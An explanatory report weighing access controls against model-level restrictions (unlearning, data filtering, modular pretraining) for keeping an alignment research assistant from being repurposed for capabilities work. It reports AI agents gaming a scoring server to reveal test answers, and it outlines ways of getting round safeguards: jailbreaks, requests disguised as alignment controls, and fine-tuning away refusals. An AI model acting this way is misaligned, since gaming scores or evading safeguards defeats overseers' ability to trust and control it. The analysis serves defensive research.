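# Access controls and model restrictions as barriers to repurposing an AI research assistant

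## AI research assistants and the barriers to repurposing them

An AI research assistant is an AI system that does research tasks such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. AI companies use these assistants for alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and for capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems more powerful. An assistant meant for alignment research may also be able to do capabilities research. Repurposing it means switching it to capabilities research, either by giving it different instructions or by training it further.

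How much repurposing matters depends partly on whether safety or capabilities research gains more from automation. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect automation to speed up both, but note that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure. In that case, capabilities could advance faster than the safeguards they require. Proposals to prevent repurposing usually restrict who can use the assistant or what it will do for any user.

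### An assistant at work

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of AI agents doing alignment research. The first is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), from April. Its researchers set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn a task from the answers of a much weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

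PGR = (strong model trained on the weak model's answers − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Each term is a test score. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model scored no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did not lower the strong model's score.

Each copy of Claude had an isolated computer to work on, a forum for sharing findings, a store for code and a remote server that returned a PGR for every submission. The researchers gave each copy a vague starting direction and otherwise left it alone. Two humans had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work over five more days, which cost about $18,000.

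The figure somewhat overstates the agents' success. Their best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) and less well to coding (0.47), and a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems produced no statistically significant gain. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' technical account of the same study, also describes agents that cheated by changing one test answer at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they found.

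The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covers more of the research cycle. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to fix ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). Four "librarian" agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before getting any results, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

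According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised that version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%.

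Suppose a developer offers an assistant like this as a hosted service. Users send requests to the developer's servers through an API, which lets one program call another, and get back code, results and a write-up. They never receive the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. This arrangement, called API-only deployment, matters because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the developer. An alignment team with an account asks the hosted assistant to make a small model less deceptive, and the assistant designs the experiments, runs them and reports the results. Another customer, or the same team a month later, might ask it to make the small model better at mathematics.

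### The same skills with a different score

The second request is very close to the first. In the August study, a method counted only if it did no significant damage to the model's general abilities, and one of the three tests of those abilities was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used GSM8K as a target instead. The researchers gave agents a small untuned model, one processor, ten hours and internet access, and told them to raise the model's score on one of seven tests using any training method they chose. The agents found their own data, wrote and debugged the training code, and changed plans when a run took too long.

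Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the April alignment study, came first. The small models it trained averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untuned models and 51.1% for the versions their own developers had tuned. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the scores are out of date. The pairing is still informative because the same model did alignment research and capabilities research within a few weeks, with similar tools, and the main difference was the metric it had to raise.

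Descriptions of the work also suggest that alignment and capabilities research involve many of the same tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "AI R&D" to mean only work that improves capabilities. The tasks it lists include forming hypotheses, designing experiments, writing the code for them, fixing bugs and building datasets. Anthropic's alignment agents did all of these. A request to fix a training script reads much the same whether the script is for alignment or capabilities research.

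Developers also see the overlap, though they tend to describe it in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company's planned automated AI researcher could also serve as an alignment researcher. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single joint effort to build advanced AI, warns that companies will have extremely strong incentives to use automated researchers for capabilities work.

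The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" research, which includes a lot of capabilities work, they check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, which includes much alignment research and some capabilities research, they ask whether a result is interesting and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, which includes parts of alignment research, they can't rely on experiments or proofs, so they have to judge the work by thinking it over.

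The 2024 essay *LLMs for Alignment Research* reports that chatbots of the time were useful for programming but useless for its author's work in mathematical philosophy. It proposes prompting and fine-tuning models so that they help safety research more than capabilities research. Errors in conceptual work are also harder to catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI agent tries to deceive them.

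This difference does little to prevent repurposing. Most of the extra skills that alignment research needs are unnecessary for number-go-up work, so an assistant good enough for the harder alignment problems would probably also be good at raising scores. But some capabilities research is also open-ended, and agents have done badly at it. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team centred at Princeton gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents had dropped promising directions on the basis of poor data and rarely changed course. For now, a repurposed assistant would therefore be most useful on capabilities tasks with a quick and reliable score.

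### Research ability in late 2026

The best recent figures on everyday research work come from inside a developer. In the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four human hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely with the kind of work:

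| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

The communication, analysis and infrastructure figures come from the same OpenAI data, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They are OpenAI's estimates for its own agents, on tasks its staff chose to hand over. An outside estimate suggests that such help speeds up research overall. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation group METR put the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times. The assistants are therefore already worth repurposing, though they still need people to steer them.

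### Two routes and three adversaries

Prompting is the simpler route. The agents in Anthropic's August study started from a written briefing on the failure to fix, the tests that would count and the rules. Someone who wants capabilities research can write a different briefing. The surrounding software is not a major obstacle, since Anthropic has released the code for its April study. But prompting does not change the model, so the person has to find wording that avoids triggering any refusals the developer trained into it.

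Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on chosen examples, which can teach it new skills or make it refuse less often. Someone who has the model's weights can do this privately. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, which the developer can inspect before training and hosting a separate copy of the model. The customer can use this copy but never receives its weights.

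Which route is open depends on what a person holds.

- **The outside user has an account.** This person can send prompts, and can fine-tune if the developer sells that service. Everything passes through the developer's servers.
- **The thief has the weights.** With enough computing power, this person can prompt and fine-tune the model with nobody watching. Thieves range from amateurs to states, and RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of weights accordingly.
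- **The insider has authorised internal access.** This person works for the developer or one of its contractors, and may have large computing clusters and unreleased models to hand. Some insiders can use a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals that developers keep for testing.

An insider who copies the weights and leaves commits theft, but one who stays and repurposes the assistant may not be breaking any rule, because a manager can move it from alignment to capabilities research as an ordinary business decision.

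### Three families of barrier

A developer can build restrictions into a model's weights by training the assistant to refuse certain requests or by trying to keep certain knowledge out of it. Any copy of the weights includes these restrictions.

Safeguards in the service operate outside the model while the developer runs it. The most common is a classifier, a small model that labels requests or answers so that the service can block or redirect them. The developer can tighten a classifier in an afternoon without retraining the assistant, and can apply different settings to different customers.

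Access controls determine who may use, fine-tune or copy the model. They include identity checks, staff permissions, security around the weights, and logs of who did what. One form, trusted access, gives vetted users a version with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic's current models combine the last two families. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to paying subscribers, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Mythos's looser safeguards mainly concern biology and cybersecurity, so the pair illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how well it would work for AI research, for which Anthropic placed separate limits on the earlier Claude Fable 5.

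A classifier that blocks requests to an AI research assistant is a separate program on the developer's servers. Debates that contrast access controls with model restrictions tend to group classifiers with the model restrictions. This seems natural to an outside user, because a blocked request looks like a refusal whether the model or a filter produced it. But someone running stolen weights has no reason to install the classifier. Safeguards like this therefore work only while the developer runs the model, and they depend on the access controls that prevent theft of the weights.

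The same dependence can arise inside the company. If staff reach the assistant through an internal route that skips the public filters, those filters don't restrain them, even though the weights have never left the company.

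## The case for access controls

People who put access controls first argue that a stolen copy of the model is not subject to the developer's filters. They want the developer to keep control of the weights and decide who may use the assistant, and on what terms, before relying on any other barrier.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this position its name. AI developers were then debating which models, code and methods to publish, and Shevlane thought that question was too narrow. A model is a file that people can copy, but they can also use it without having the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

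Publishing only part of a model doesn't have the same effect. Researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive answers. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online had a complete chatbot. Shevlane concludes that no amount of disclosure would let people do good with such a technology without also letting them do harm. An alignment assistant would have the same problem, since anyone with enough of it to run alignment experiments could run other experiments too.

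Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how much. Developers can build these controls into the software or into their own procedures. For example, they could prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis by removing medical text from the training data, or by vetting customers and turning away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the system or making a copy that lacks the use controls. They include keeping the weights secret, defending the servers against theft, and capping the number of queries, which slows distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one). To keep an assistant from being repurposed for capabilities research, a developer would rely on use controls against prompting and modification controls against fine-tuning.

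In principle, a developer could apply both on the user's own computer. Shevlane lists several methods from the technical literature, such as encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, or adding extra weights that ruin its performance if anyone changes them. But Shevlane calls local control "an uphill struggle" and prefers hosting the model in the cloud. Users then have no copy to alter, and the developer can monitor how they use the model, block accounts, change the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

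A developer that hosts the model can still allow some modification by vetting fine-tuning jobs before running them. It could also run outside researchers' programs for analysing the model's internals and return the results. Some alignment research depends on this kind of inspection, so a service that offered only prompts and answers would exclude part of the work that an alignment assistant is supposed to help.

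Shevlane concedes that structured access gives developers a lot of power, including over customers they have a commercial interest in. Shevlane's remedy is to let governments or independent bodies set the rules, perhaps through a shared platform that hosts models from many developers.

### The dependence argument

The reasoning that puts access first has four steps:

1. Alignment and capabilities research call for the same skills.
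2. Whoever holds the weights can train away a restriction inside them.
3. Filters, logs, bans and updates work only while the developer runs the model.
4. A developer therefore has to control access before it can count on its other safeguards.

Some requests are unambiguous despite the overlap in skills. For example, a customer who asks for a higher mathematics score has stated the purpose of the work. But the overlap makes it hard to remove the unwanted ability and keep the rest. OpenAI at first shared only small versions of its early language model GPT-2 because it believed they would write less convincing fake news, but those versions were also weaker in general. Modular pretraining is a newer attempt to avoid this loss of general ability. It is meant to confine chosen knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can remove.

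Removing a model's trained refusals takes less work than restoring knowledge left out of its training. *Preventing AI Misuse* (Clifford), a GPT-4-era overview for policymakers, cites a study in which researchers reversed the safety training of several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $200. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a test on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers fine-tuned it on 110 such viruses, and the resulting model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, so the filtering had been a partial obstacle.

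The problem may be worse for AI research than the biology result suggests. Many machine learning papers and much of the code are public, and an alignment assistant would keep most of the relevant skills anyway. But retraining takes computing power and some expertise, and an ordinary customer who can only send prompts still faces the trained refusals.

Filters and logs depend, almost by definition, on the developer hosting the model. Clifford notes that someone running a downloaded model can often disable its filters by changing a few lines of code. A developer could impose a kind of ban by giving out copies that need a licence key and letting the key expire. Shevlane regards such keys as less secure than hosting, and the developer still could not see what anyone was doing with the model before the key expired.

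Every safeguard that runs in the service therefore needs access control. A model that never had a dangerous skill, and was expensive to retrain, would slow down a thief even without access control. But this approach is poorly suited to an alignment assistant, because removing its research skills would defeat its purpose. The argument that safeguards depend on access control is thus stronger for AI research than for a customer service chatbot, which doesn't need to know any virology.

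Access controls are far from sufficient, though. A developer could secure the weights perfectly and verify every customer's identity, yet still fulfil every request for capabilities research. Someone has to decide what the assistant may be used for, and the service has to detect violations. Approved customers can also disguise what they are doing. Within 24 hours of GPT-4's release, users had found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5 did better. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The company still thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch the people using them, which depends on accounts and logs.

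Every safeguard in the service depends on keeping the weights secure, so a single theft of the weights defeats them all. Someone who accepts the four steps therefore has reason to spend heavily on security and to want some barrier that doesn't depend on it.

### One model under two sets of terms

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the clearest example of access controls limiting what users can do with a model without changing its weights. The two models share the same weights, as do the two 5.2 versions, according to Anthropic's system card, which reports its safety tests. Fable has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as signs of distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

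Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It planned to give biologists the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still on. Anthropic could vary the terms by field and by customer without training a second model.

In October Anthropic sorted its cybersecurity customers into tiers. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives a reason that would apply equally well to AI research: the skills that let a security team find and fix a flaw also let an attacker exploit it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under the safeguards for different tiers, giving the model five attempts at each of ten simulated, multi-stage cyber operations.

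| Terms | Who qualifies | Result of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | Any customer | Safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt |
| Defense Access | Teams protecting their own systems, and some individual researchers | Safeguards blocked 46 at some point; 4 succeeded |
| Red Team Access | Security testing firms, and in-house or government teams that stage mock attacks | No blocks; 34 succeeded |

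The top result works out at 68%. On the same benchmark, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page gives Opus 5.5 a score of 67.6% with no safeguards. For these tasks, then, an organisation with Red Team Access had practically the full skill of the model and a member of the public had none of it, entirely because of the service settings. The trials don't show how well the lower tiers would stop someone who disguised the task.

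Anthropic vets applicants more strictly for access tiers that remove more blocks. It aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days. Applications for Red Team Access can take a few weeks, and individual researchers aren't eligible. A further tier, for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, involves the US government in each review. Red Team customers still face blocks on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

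Vetting is harder to apply to AI research than to cybersecurity. A reviewer can check that a hospital owns the network it wants to test, and a criminal gang will usually fail the same check. But the organisations with the best claim to an alignment assistant include AI companies that also do capabilities research, often with the same staff and computers. Verifying their identity doesn't establish how they will use the assistant later. An access tier for alignment research would need conditions on the work itself and a way to detect when the work changes.

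### Revoking access and learning from abuse

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone. No one can withdraw an open-weight model this way after its release.

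The episode also showed that Anthropic could revoke access far better than it could identify users. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to shut out its American customers too. Ordinary accounts are a weak form of identity in general, and banning one does little to stop someone who has many others. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of the next version, says that distillers often work through thousands of fake accounts.

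The government had acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by 30 June the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Every customer got the fix when service resumed the next day. A developer that had released the model's weights could only have asked people to install an update.

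The bypass was minor, since every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Because Amazon's researchers found the bypass, the case is better evidence of quick repair than of quick detection. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic loosened the safeguards again as it refined them. With Fable 5.1, it began letting general users look for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November, early tests of Fable 5.2 recorded about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1.

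Logs could be more useful for catching misuse of an AI research assistant than for catching a single dangerous question. Someone repurposing an assistant would probably send a long series of requests, most of them ordinary, and their purpose might be clear only when they are read together. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

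Business customers disliked the policy, and the company has since designed an alternative in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs on the records, but by default the customer does any human review. That may be reasonable for a bank worried about a rogue employee, but it would be a weak check on an AI company that had decided to repurpose an alignment assistant, because the reviewers would work for that company.

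### Differential access

The arrangements described so far mainly keep people out. Differential access, a 2025 proposal for cybersecurity, also aims to give defenders a lead over attackers. The developer first grades the model's cyber skills on a scale from none to those of a well-resourced state. It then considers which defenders could use the model securely and whose work protects the most other people. It promotes the widest possible access to weak models, manages access to stronger ones in tiers, and restricts the most dangerous to a few selected defenders.

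The developer has several levers for this:

- **Identity.** Applicants go through background checks, log in with hardware keys and renew their approval from time to time.
- **General limits.** The developer can raise or lower the number of requests, the computing power behind each answer, the length of text the model can handle, and whether a customer may fine-tune it.
- **Limits on particular skills.** It can open or close certain tools, command-line access, or the subjects that a classifier lets through.
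- **Monitoring.** It records how each customer uses the model and adjusts the terms.

A favoured defender might get more computing power and technical help from the start, or might apply to have one restriction lifted for a stated job. In the strictest version, the model's owner runs the security test and gives the customer the findings but no access to the model.

For AI research, the equivalent would be to give alignment teams early access, higher limits and engineering support. That could offset some of the advantage that capabilities research gets from clearer scores. The general limits would be less selective, because a cap on requests slows both kinds of work. Letting the assistant launch only small training runs looks more promising, but it would restrict the scale of a repurposed assistant's experiments more than their purpose. The agents in Anthropic's August alignment study and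 those in *PostTrainBench* all trained their models on a single processor.

The proposal also describes a danger in being too strict. Restrictions can't stop every adversary from stealing or building a strong model, and defenders who have never worked with comparable tools will be unprepared for those who succeed. Alignment researchers outside the big developers could also be left studying last year's models while capabilities teams inside use the newest.

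### Safety as a property of the model

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, makes a broader argument against relying on the model. It starts with phishing emails, which can be ordinary messages asking someone to open a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is never shown to the model, so to refuse all phishing emails the model would have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, where the content is harmful however it is used.

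This supports the first step of the dependence argument, and requests for help with training scripts fit the pattern well. A developer that wanted to be certain of preventing repurposing with refusals alone would have to make the assistant refuse to write training code, which would also make it useless for alignment work.

Narayanan and Kapoor, however, recommend putting most defences where attackers use the output, as email scanners and lists of malicious websites do for phishing, rather than gatekeeping the models. They reason that if safety lies mostly outside the model, releasing the weights may make little difference for some risks, and that people should measure the added risk case by case. The one clear advantage they grant hosted models is monitoring. Judging an account after hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, and the prospect of a ban or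 prosecution may deter some people. They add that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

Cullen's (2024) reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts many of these points but rejects the blanket conclusion. It argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers have to decide case by case. For an alignment assistant, a trained refusal might be worth having against blatant requests even if it can't catch subtle ones.

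Capabilities research has no obvious counterpart to the email scanner. It produces a method or a stronger model, and any harm comes later, when someone trains that model at scale or uses it. The nearest downstream defences would be limits on large computing clusters and safety tests before a new model's release. Both would apply regardless of which assistant had done the research or whether its developer had approved the user.

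## The case for restricting the model itself

People who favour restricting the model argue that a single theft of the weights defeats access controls. Chan and colleagues, writing about biology, warn that insiders can also bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. A skill that the model never learned is missing from every copy, so a stolen password or a dishonest employee cannot provide access to it.

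The argument works only if the skill is gone. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppression, which hides a skill, from removal, which erases it. To tell the two apart, researchers attack the model by fine-tuning it on text about the forbidden subject. They measure how much text, usually counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), it takes to bring the skill back. A model that needs a lot has high tamper resistance.

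### Refusals and unlearning

Developers add refusals after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They train the model on examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. This changes what the model does with its knowledge far more than it changes the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities intact under a thin "wrapper". It also reports that hostile fine-tuning had consistently undone safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps (updates to the weights), and often within a few dozen. This is consistent with the cost of reversing the safety training of Meta's Llama models, which was under $200.

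Even when a customer can only send prompts, whether the model refuses depends on how the request looks. Siddiqui and colleagues note that attackers often pass off harmful requests as educational. Someone repurposing an alignment assistant could describe a run meant to raise mathematics scores as the control condition of a study on honesty.

Unlearning targets a model's knowledge of a forbidden subject. In one common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the developer trains the finished model so that text on that subject produces scrambled internal activity, while other text produces the usual activity. Circuit breaking is similar, but pushes the activity at right angles to its original direction. Both methods make the model start failing questions on the subject.

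The knowledge tends to come back quickly. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no attempt to teach them biology, and the models soon lost their protection. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might remove the safeguard by accident.

Ideally, unlearning would produce the model that the developer would have got by training without the unwanted data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that efficient methods, which make local adjustments to a finished model, can't achieve this because their outcome depends on the order of the model's earlier training.

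### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead keep the material out of pretraining, so the weights never adjust to it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and trying to leave out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of words such as "pathogen", which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier late in training to restore harmless documents that the word list had caught.

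The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about dangerous biology, over roughly 10,000 steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining could.

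That is still a small attack in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues say anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to find than computing power. The harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge they used, together with its tests, cost its makers over $200,000.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using information they were given. The filtered models did well on an open-book test in which each question came with the abstract of a paper containing the answer. Circuit breaking remained effective in this test, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

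Later work has tried to filter training data more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, to represent separating a dangerous subject from a closely related harmless one. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and filtered individual tokens, so a paragraph on farming could stay in the data without its sentence on food poisoning. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th when whole documents were filtered. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but no measurable ability in other subjects.

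Filtering also made refusal training more effective. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the one pretrained without medical tokens declined about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. They suggest this is because the filtered model only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter removed, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. They count the medical tokens an attacker needs to bring the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, down to the unfiltered model's level on medical articles. The results for their largest model, which has about a billion weights, also show how much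 each method harms performance in neighbouring subjects. The last three columns give the rise in error on test answers compared with the unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens to restore | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
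| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

RMU did the most damage to medical answers but barely slowed the attacker, so a model's failure on a test is poor evidence that it has lost the knowledge. Suppression during pretraining raised the number of tokens the attack needed twentyfold, to 2.09 million, but that is only about one ten-thousandth of the text that Glarou and Jaggi used to pretrain the model.

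Glarou and Jaggi's figures are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi stop counting when the model predicts medical articles as well as a small unfiltered model does, and some of that improvement may come from learning how such articles are written. *Deep Ignorance* tests for specific facts. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model still scored lower than the document-filtered one at the end of a much longer attack.

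Researchers also disagree about why filtered models resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) accepts that complete filtering leaves no trace of the excluded data in the weights. But it argues that this doesn't settle how fast the model will learn the subject later, since safe data can build features that support the same task. In its experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models, a single pass over some of the unfiltered model's attention weights changed how they represented the same function, without altering the model's outputs. Under the attack tested, the unfiltered model then relearned more slowly than the filtered one. The result covers particular runs and a particular budget, and an attacker who fine-tunes all the weights may fare differently. Still, it means that slow relearning alone can't prove that a model lacks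 features that support a skill.

### Modular pretraining

With filtering, a developer must choose one set of skills for all users. To give virologists one model and the public another, a company would have to pretrain both. Modular pretraining is an attempt to produce both from a single training run.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried an early form on a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They reserved some of the weights for biology, let biology articles update only those, and set those weights to zero after training. An attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the lost biology, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The method slowed general learning by 6%. It coped better than filtering with mislabelled articles, because biology that was not labelled as such still tended to settle in the reserved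 weights.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing a large block of weights known as an MLP. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject. With four subjects, the output of the block is

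output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

where x is the input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

Labels on the training data determine which weights can change. A batch of virology papers runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but in the main experiment it updated the core only half the time. A batch of general text always updates the core. One time in five it also runs through a randomly chosen module, so that the core works well whether or not a module is on. After training, the developer removes a subject by leaving its module out.

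To score the results, Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training the baseline needed to reach the tested model's loss ÷ the baseline's full training

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through its training. Ratios should be near 1 for subjects the developer keeps and as low as possible for those it removes.

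The first test used two million synthetic children's stories, a model of 26 million weights, and four restricted story topics. The comparison methods were filtering, MaxEnt, and two kinds of branching. Filtering used a separate model for each set of topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains the model to guess as evenly as possible on unwanted text. In branching, the developer pretrains one model on general text, then fine-tunes either a full copy or a small add-on called a LoRA adapter on each restricted topic.

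| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching, full copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching, LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering, while the attack almost completely reversed MaxEnt. Much of predicting a children's story is knowing ordinary English, which the core keeps, so the ratio can be as high as 0.77 even for a topic that is supposed to be gone.

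The main experiment used real research material and models with 800 million weights. The core data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web text, general scientific papers and computer code. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language, with about 40 million tokens each. GRAM and the LoRA adapters roughly matched filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Filtering required five times as much training, because each of the five combinations tested needed its own run. MaxEnt again looked effective until the researchers attacked it.

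The attack was small, using about half a million tokens from each removed subject and up to 200 passes over them. It removed most of MaxEnt's protection, while GRAM's held about as well as filtering's. Roland and colleagues consider this attacker limited and expect that one with much more data or computing power would partly restore the skill even in a filtered model.

GRAM's modules work together, so one training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations, whereas the LoRA adapters interfered with one another. GRAM also handled missing labels better than filtering or LoRA adapters did. When the researchers hid half the labels from a model with 400 million weights, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. This may be the more important result, because developers will never label their training data perfectly.

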